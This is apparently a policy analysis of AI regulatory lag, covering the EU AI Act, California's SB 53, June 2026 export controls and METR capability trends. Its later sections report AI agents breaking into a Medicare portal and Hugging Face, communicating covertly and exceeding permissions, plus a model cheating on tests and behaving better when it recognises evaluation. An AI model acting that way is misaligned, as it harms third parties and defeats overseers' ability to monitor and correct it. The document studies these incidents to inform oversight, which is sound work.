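The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties start on different dates. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and test the riskiest ones, but the Commission could not fine those developers until a year later.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027. It has also postponed the duties on AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

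| Rule | First draft | Binds developers | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 |
| AI Act, fines for those developers | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 |
| AI Act, AI inside regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

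SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois has gone further with SB 315. Ramzanali and Lenhart wrote in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (December 2026) that Illinois would soon make frontier developers hire independent auditors, so that duty did not yet apply.

Counting from the first draft can misstate the rule lag. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so the lag for those models began when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. From then, it was 32 months to the first duties and 44 to the first possible fines. California's figure is too short because SB 53 replaced SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024, California took 23 months.

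Legislators deliberately included a good part of each delay to give developers notice. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, so more than half of its 22-month delay came after the legislature had finished. The EU gave developers of general-purpose models a year to prepare for their duties and another year before fines. Passing the laws faster would not have shortened these notice periods, and advocates of slower, announced updates would defend them.

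The EU can also move faster than it did when it passed the AI Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards firms needed were not ready, and the change became law eight months later. But that amendment eased the demands on firms, and one that added to them would probably meet more resistance.

### Clauses for revising the rules

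Legislators knew that parts of these laws would become outdated. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission must amend that figure as algorithms and hardware improve. It would do so by delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months, and they can end it early if both say they won't object.

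In her Verfassungsblog article, Emborg accepts that wide delegation gives up some democratic legitimacy for speed, though she thinks the right to object keeps the Commission under control. Parliament had wanted the Commission to be able to add new areas to the list of high-risk uses. The final Act lets it add uses only within the areas already listed, so addressing a danger in an unlisted area still requires new legislation.

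Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after its legal deadline and about three weeks before the developers' duties began. The Act requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage reviews of the code but sets no schedule for them.

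Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can change them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, so a definition that was already out of date when the department reported would stay in force for another year.

California's law can adapt faster in another way, because it leaves most of the detail to developers. A large developer must follow the safety framework it has published, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days of making it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes this as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. The rule lag for a new safeguard could then be a few weeks, but the developer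 decides whether to add it and could weaken its framework just as quickly.

As of December 2026, none of these clauses appears to have changed a rule. The Commission does not seem to have amended the computing threshold or replaced the code, and California's first recommendations were not yet due. The one large revision to the AI Act went through the ordinary legislative process. The oldest of the clauses is little more than two years old, so it is too early to call them a failure or to know from experience how fast they work.

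### The June export controls

The United States government acted much faster in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day. The order followed an executive order of 2 June and lasted 18 days, until the department withdrew it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

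Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for cybersecurity tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm described the order as the first known American use of export controls for this purpose.

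Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision to lift the controls was based on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported. The government had therefore obtained commitments through its intervention in far less time than any legislature would have needed.

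Acting this quickly had drawbacks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary agency rules. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

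For an adaptive regulator, the lack of a published standard is a practical problem as well as a constitutional one. A rival developer could not tell from the order how weak a safeguard had to be before the government would act, so it had little idea what to fix. It could reasonably conclude that good relations with officials mattered as much as good safeguards. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic asked for a power to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

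A statute can allow fast action too. Since August 2026 the AI Act has let the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, under conditions published in advance. But like the American order, that power deals with one model at a time and leaves the general rule unchanged.

### How quickly capability grows

METR's time horizon is the usual measure of AI progress. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

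In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend.

| Trend since | Doubling time in days | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | about 4 times |
| 2023 | 131 | about 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 | about 17 times |

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's original chart as showing a doubling every four months. That is an eightfold increase each year, which falls between the two faster rates in the table.

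By this measure, models changed a great deal while legislators worked. GPT-4, released in March 2023 while the European Parliament was still writing its rules for general-purpose models, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released five days after those rules began to bind developers, had a horizon of 214 minutes, about 61 times as long. California spent only a year on SB 53, but in roughly that time the longest horizon rose eightfold, from 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

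These figures are imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Changing the set of tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from about 10 times to 17. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more have times measured from people doing them, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. In March it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

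The measure works worst for the strongest models, because they can do nearly every task in the set. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of recent months could be real or a statistical artefact. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but its full title still describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

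A doubling also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some leading models of 2024 were still within that easier range, which may partly explain the 89-day figure. It can't be the full explanation, because horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. They doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 that November.

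### Capability is not danger

A time horizon measures capability. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explains that it stands for the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. It is not how long a model can work unsupervised, and METR notes that models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart covers only programming and AI research and does not show how likely an AI takeover is.

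The danger could grow faster or slower than the horizon. If the horizon doubled every four months, a danger that rose with its square would double every two months, and one that rose with its square root would double every eight. Better safeguards could hold the danger steady while capability grew. A particular danger might also be absent until models can complete every step of an attack, and then appear within one generation.

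An average can hide such a jump. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third and has mixed results on the rest, according to METR. A regulator worried about one kind of cyberattack needs to know which group that attack falls into, and can't learn this from the agent's time horizon.

### How much delay is tolerable

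Suppose all the same that risk does double at a steady rate, every d months. Let D be the age in months of the evidence behind a rule, which includes both the evidence lag and the rule lag. If the rule was right for the risk at the time of the evidence, then the present risk exceeds what the rule allows for by a factor of

2^(D/d)

If d is 4 months and the evidence is a year old, the factor is 2³ = 8. To keep the factor within 2, the regulator can allow a delay D of at most 4 months. In general, to keep it within F, the regulator can allow a delay of at most d × log₂F.

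| Risk doubles every | Factor after a year's delay | Longest delay for a factor of 2 | Longest delay for a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 8 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 2 | 12 months | 24 months |

The evidence behind a rule also keeps ageing after the rule takes effect. With a four-month doubling time, a rule that starts with year-old evidence and stays in force for a year is too lax by a factor of 8 on its first day and 64 on its last.

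Under these assumptions, no statute in the first table could keep a fixed safety requirement within a factor of 2. Even a delegated act under the AI Act would have trouble, although the June export controls took days. The ordinary three months for objections to a delegated act would leave the Commission one of the four available months to gather evidence and draft it, and a six-month objection period would exceed the four months by itself.

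But much of what these laws require does not become outdated in this way. Duties to report serious incidents and publish test results are as useful for a powerful model as for a weak one. The calculation applies to rules that fix a quantity, such as a minimum level of protection against theft or a maximum rate of successful attacks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain few of these, so their age does less harm than the table suggests. Delay would do much more harm if legislators turned them from reporting laws into laws that limit risk.

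### Allowing for growth in advance

A regulator that knows it will be late can write the expected growth into the rule. How well this works depends on how well it can predict the rate. METR's trends since 2024 and since 2023 imply growth over a year of about 17 times and 7 times. If risk followed one of them, a rule that ignored growth would be wrong by a factor of between 7 and 17 after a year. A rule that used the wrong one of the two trends would be wrong by only

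17.4/6.9 ≈ 2.5

A regulator that did not know which trend was right could plan for 11-fold growth, the geometric mean of the trends. Its estimate would then be off by a factor of at most about 1.6.

Extrapolating growth therefore gives a regulator more time before its estimate is off by a factor of 2. A regulator that ignores growth has only 89 days on the faster trend. If it extrapolates from the wrong trend, it has about nine months, and if it plans for a path midway between the two, it has about 18. That is long enough for California to pass a bill, or for a published schedule of yearly reviews.

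A law could require developers to improve their protection against theft of model weights by a set amount every six months, unless the regulator finds that risk is growing more slowly. Kydland and Prescott would count this as a rule, since officials say in advance how it will change. The computing thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53, by contrast, stay the same until someone changes them.

The method fails if the trend changes. If a regulator planned for doubling every 89 days and growth then slowed to the average since 2019, doubling every 196 days, its rule would be almost 5 times too strict after a year. If growth stopped, the rule would be 17 times too strict, and firms would be paying for protection against a danger that had not appeared. A regulator has to decide which of these errors it prefers to risk, and make the scheduled increases easy to suspend.

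### If growth slows or speeds up

Some people expect AI systems to improve more slowly at real work than at METR's tasks, because jobs involve other people, shifting goals and results that no program can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the steep forecasts. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

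Not all of OpenAI's own figures suggest slow growth. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. If the mix of tasks stayed much the same, the length of task at which agents succeeded 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

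Both findings can be true because they concern different levels of reliability. The right one for a regulator to use depends on the danger. An attacker who can retry after each failure may need only a modest success rate, while a model would need a very high one to evade its overseers for months. Naam's slower figure is the better guide to the second kind of danger, and a longer delay may be safe there.

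Slower growth helps a late regulator considerably. With a seven-month doubling, a year's delay leaves a rule too lax by a factor of 3.3 instead of 8. If growth stopped being exponential, the problem would shrink by itself. For example, if risk rose each year by a fixed amount equal to its level today, a rule based on year-old evidence would be too lax by a factor of 2 next year but only by about 1.1 ten years later.

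There is also evidence of faster growth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Benchmark points don't convert directly into doublings of risk, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how fast risk is growing. If a risk that had doubled every four months sped up by the same ratio, it would double about every nine weeks, and year-old evidence would understate it by a factor of about 52.

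### When mistakes can be put right

The calculation gives how far a rule falls behind, but a regulator must still choose what factor to accept. The choice depends mostly on whether people can repair the harm. With a four-month doubling time, accepting a factor of 8 allows a delay of a year, while a factor of 1.5 allows about ten weeks.

Suppose a rule against AI fraud would have held losses to $1 million a month when officials gathered their evidence, but monthly losses double every four months until they revise it. The losses above that level would total about $28 million over a year's delay and about $1.8 million over a four-month delay. The longer delay therefore costs about $27 million more, which a regulator can compare with the benefits of consulting properly and giving firms notice. Victims could also receive compensation later. This comparison doesn't work for a permanent catastrophe,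 which is why supporters of preset limits want a margin in place beforehand.

This again favours a routine timetable combined with an emergency power to suspend a model within days. The June order shows that a government can act that quickly. But the order lacked a published test for using the power, and a legislature could write one now.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A measurement of how fast the danger from AI grows is still missing. Researchers could repeat the same test at regular intervals, for example by measuring how often new models, with their safeguards on, help an attacker break into a standard set of systems. If the success rate rose much more slowly than time horizons, revising the rules yearly might be enough. Incident reports under SB 53 could also help, though officials would have to allow for wider use of AI and for incidents that come to light late.

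Better estimates of capability would help a regulator that extrapolates from trends. METR's two recent trends differ by a factor of 2.5 after a year, but the upper end of its interval for Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the central estimate, so a single new model would barely distinguish between them. The trends would be easier to distinguish after two years, when they would differ by a factor of more than 6. Testing models on more long tasks with measured human times would make it possible to distinguish them sooner.

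The revision clauses will soon produce evidence. California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature's response will show whether annual advice leads to annual changes. For the AI Act, the useful measure is how many months pass between the first convincing study showing that 10^25 FLOP is the wrong threshold and a delegated act that replaces it. If that takes four months, the Act can probably keep up with a risk that doubles every four months. If it takes two years, the Commission will need to build growth into the threshold or rely on its power to restrict individual models when dangers are urgent.

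## Whether a regulator can see what it needs to learn

The power to act within days is useful only if the regulator learns of a danger in time. The models behind adaptive regulation assume an informative signal, meaning evidence that tends to differ depending on whether a technology is dangerous or safe. For frontier AI, most of that evidence is inside the companies.

### What disclosure laws reveal

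A regulator would want to know what a developer's models can do, how well its safeguards work, how it uses unreleased models, and what has gone wrong. California's SB 53 makes developers disclose something about each. In their report on the law, Ziosi and colleagues say these disclosures should ease the evidence dilemma by giving legislators better evidence for later rules. The table draws on the summary of developers' duties in the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

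| Subject | What large developers must disclose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A public report before each new frontier model, including results of safety assessments | Developers choose most of the tests |
| Safeguards | A public safety framework, reviewed yearly | Nobody routinely checks that they follow it |
| Internal use | A summary of risk assessments for the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The public never sees it |
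| Incidents | A report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Few kinds of incident count |

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find out whether a company has kept its commitments. In September 2026 the state passed laws that set standards for auditors and create a register of them, but it does not yet require frontier developers to hire one.

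The narrow definition of an incident probably matters most for learning. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), developers need to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in losses. Legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This definition leaves out many near misses, which are the best evidence a regulator can get about a disaster that has not happened yet.

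A broader definition is hard to write. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to a statement from California's governor published in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026). Companies disclose some things voluntarily, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that have published safety policies. These policies describe what a company intends to do, but a regulator also needs to know what the company has done. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to assess a model's risks before using it widely inside the company, and to promise to tell the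 authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

### How long the 2026 incidents stayed hidden

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an unreleased model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), citing OpenAI's statement, reports that it instead broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patients' records.

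Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The dates below are Australian.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
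| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June (17 June in the United States), so OpenAI's email came 84 days later. If risk doubled every four months, an 84-day delay in getting evidence would leave a rule too lax by a factor of 1.6 before anyone began to revise it.

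Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. It found the record only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review billions of earlier runs. The Australian government's systems had also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). After OpenAI's email, the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff checked it about a day and a half later and did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September. The first email was also partly wrong. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved.

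OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack much faster. Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had evidence that they were responsible. But this depended partly on luck. The alert that started the investigation was about the agents' separate activity inside OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and investigators made the connection when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face recognised from its own inquiry.

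The nine days also leave out earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages through a software storage service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. Counting from 26 May, OpenAI took 55 days to understand how serious the problem was. Its report says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the messages were. A government supervisor that received the same alerts might have asked more questions, but it could also have made the same mistake.

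Other developers had similar incidents. In July, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

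A panel of experts convened by California's governor has recommended that developers report more kinds of incident, and within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If such rules had covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the government would have known 69 days after the breach under a 15-day deadline, or 56 days after it under a 48-hour deadline. Either would have been sooner than the 83 days it took, but no reporting deadline could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach.

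Developers can shorten that part of the delay only by monitoring their models during training and testing. OpenAI has asked California to require such monitoring. It says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate when it already knew what to look for. A duty to monitor would also stop developers from avoiding the reporting deadline by not looking for incidents.

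### Why a passed test may mean little

A test result informs a regulator only if dangerous models are more likely to fail than safe ones. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A model that passes then has only a 5% chance of being dangerous:

(0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05

But if the test really flags only 10% of dangerous models, a model that passes is still 20% likely to be dangerous, so the regulator has learned nothing. If it still believes the test flags 80% of them, it will relax its rules for no good reason. A test could fail like this because it measures badly, because models behave differently when tested, or because the developer withholds what it knows.

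Measurements can be poor even when no one behaves badly. METR's time-horizon tests became unreliable for the strongest models partly because only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. A regulator can ask for harder tests and allow a wide margin for error, but penalising dishonest developers would not solve this problem.

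In June 2026, METR (2026) also had trouble testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated, either by exploiting faults in the test or by using methods that the instructions ruled out. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counts attempts that involve cheating | Time horizon in hours | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
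| Leaves them out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | over 270 | Outside the tests' reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. This was a reasonable judgement, but a regulator could not use the same method to detect a sudden jump in ability, since the trend would suggest that no jump had occurred. The regulator would also depend on the developer's scores.

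A model may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment, which suggests that it could sometimes tell when it was being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see it misbehave 2% of the time. If its successor misbehaves just as often in ordinary use but recognises 95% of tests, they will see it misbehave 0.5% of the time, and it will appear four times safer.

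METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack includes discouraging unsafe behaviour during training. If its next models seem to misbehave less, either the training has worked or the misbehaviour has become harder to find. METR says that evaluators can't tell which from a test shortly before release, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. They could then compare how a model behaves in tests with records of its everyday work.

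Another check is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against this reasoning, because doing so could teach them to leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on this reasoning. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour. A regulator that only counted alerts might take a fall in alerts as good news. It would learn more by asking what share of deliberately planted examples of misbehaviour the monitor catches, and whether that share is falling.

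A developer that wants to mislead the regulator can choose easy tests, leave results out of a filing or delay a report. It is hard to prove that a company did any of these on purpose. OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell Australia what it knew, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". His remark suggests the company wanted a fuller picture first, but the dates alone don't show whether it had another motive.

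A developer can keep a test result to itself, and better tests would not prevent this. The usual remedies are penalties, whistleblower protection, and evidence from people the company does not control. SB 53's penalties are weak. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and the law exempts misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The California panel would extend the law's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.

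Any of the three faults could produce the constant understatement b in the earlier formula for how far a regulator's estimate lags behind the true value. A regulator that treats every understatement as dishonesty may focus on fines when it needs a harder test.

### Models that change after approval

Most rules on testing assume that a model stays the same after testing. In the Lawfare essay *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) considers what would happen if models kept learning from their users, which AI researchers call continual learning. As of December 2025, no company had released a general-purpose model that could learn continually the way a person does, but several were trying.

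Such a model might gain a dangerous ability or lose a safeguard after the regulator has approved it. For example, a university laboratory could unintentionally teach its copy more about dangerous biology over time. Training compute would become a poorer proxy for risk, because the model would keep learning after the developer had finished training it. Rules that cover whole companies would also become less effective, since the developer would no longer control everything its model learned.

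The number of copies makes one-off approval especially weak. Suppose 1,000 organisations each train their own copy through daily use, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming dangerous within a year. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If one of a model's 1,000 copies had become dangerous, testing the original model would reveal nothing wrong. An inspector who examined 50 copies at random would have only a 5% chance of finding the dangerous one.

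Wilf-Townsend expects that continual learning would increase pressure for continuous monitoring, perhaps of each user's copy of a model, and warns that such monitoring could seriously invade people's privacy. A regulator could instead restrict what developers allow their models to learn from users. It is not yet clear whether a developer could block harmful learning while allowing the rest.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that a version of the problem already exists. The agents left notes, tools and stolen credentials where later agents could find them, and on 19 July agents running a different model used some of this material to regain administrator access. A test of one agent starting from nothing would have missed what many agents could do by sharing material in this way. Evaluators can partly allow for this by testing groups of agents over longer periods, but they cannot foresee everything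 that agents will find after approval.

### What officials can still observe

People who think a regulator can keep up reply that it does not have to measure risk directly. It can observe how much computing power a company uses, how much the company spends and which staff can use unreleased models, and it can question those staff. The California panel wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the panel's plan would also let the state cap that amount.

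Companies can dispute what a test result means, but it is harder for them to hide a large data centre or a billion-dollar budget. Information about data centres and spending would help a regulator decide which companies need closer attention and whether a developer is obeying a limit on compute. It is much less useful for telling a dangerous model from a safer one. OpenAI says the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. The research model's training had emphasised persistence and working with other agents. A regulator that knew only the two models' scale would not have known which to worry about.

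Outside reviewers can fill some of this gap after an incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, produced a 91-page analysis of the attack within about six weeks. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through a shared message board. When they noticed gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts, which METR (2026) says greatly strengthened the analysis. Much of the evidence about the Medicare breach had also been in OpenAI's records for two months before anyone looked. A regulator could learn a lot by requiring companies to keep complete records and let outsiders search them.

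But OpenAI decided what the reviewers could examine. It asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. Redwood Research says that OpenAI redacted some important information and that the two could not agree on how to describe what was missing. METR said that OpenAI's review of its earlier work on GPT-5.6 Sol had not changed METR's conclusions, but that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR also warned readers not to treat that evaluation as formal oversight.

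Evaluators also have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the laboratories. A METR employee told California's senate that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to do so, according to CalMatters. The panel suggested that officials could assign evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the panel would also require licensed evaluators to give the state their unredacted findings. These proposals would directly address the problems that METR and Redwood Research described, but legislators still have to pass them.

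### Finding out how much goes unseen

OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If every developer did the same and published when each incident happened, when it was discovered and when the authorities learned of it, regulators could see whether delays in discovery are getting shorter. A drop from two months to a few days would greatly strengthen the case that a regulator can keep up.

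A list of discovered incidents would still omit the ones nobody has found. Regulators could estimate how many are missing by having two teams search the same records separately. Suppose a developer's team finds 40 incidents, outside reviewers find 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The reviewers found half of the developer's 40, so their own 30 are probably about half of all incidents. That suggests a total of about 60. The two teams together have found 50, so about 10 are missing. The true number would be higher if both teams tended to overlook the same kinds of incident.

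Evaluators' skill can also be measured. A developer could train a model to have a hidden dangerous ability, or to behave well only when it recognises a test, and ask evaluators who do not know this to assess it alongside ordinary models. Varying the evaluators' access would show how much their success depends on reading the model's reasoning or seeing internal records. Regulators could then require the kinds of access that help most. If evaluators missed most of the planted dangers even with full access, regulators would have strong reason to prefer limits that do not depend on test results, such as fixed shares of compute.

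## What developers have done when rules were announced

The ratchet effect and He's simulation of firms that learn both rest on assumptions about how companies react to rules. The record of what AI developers have actually done is short, since the EU's first duties for general-purpose models date only from August 2025. It already includes full compliance, minimal compliance, delayed or withheld releases, and attempts to change the rule itself. It may also include redesign to avoid coverage, but this is harder to establish. Showing that a rule caused any of these responses requires knowing what the developer would have done without it.

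### Signing the European code

Developers backed or rejected the EU's code of practice within three weeks of its publication on 10 July 2025. The European Commission keeps a list of those that signed.

| Response | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
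| Refused | Meta |

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI eight days after it was published. Euronews (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, which it considered harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). The Commission's list of signatories does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese developer.

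Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary, but it has advantages. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that don't sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The signatures were plainly a response to the code, but its effect on conduct is much less clear, because the largest signatories had already promised to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Meta refused to sign, but it must still show in some other way that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

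### What developers published under California's law

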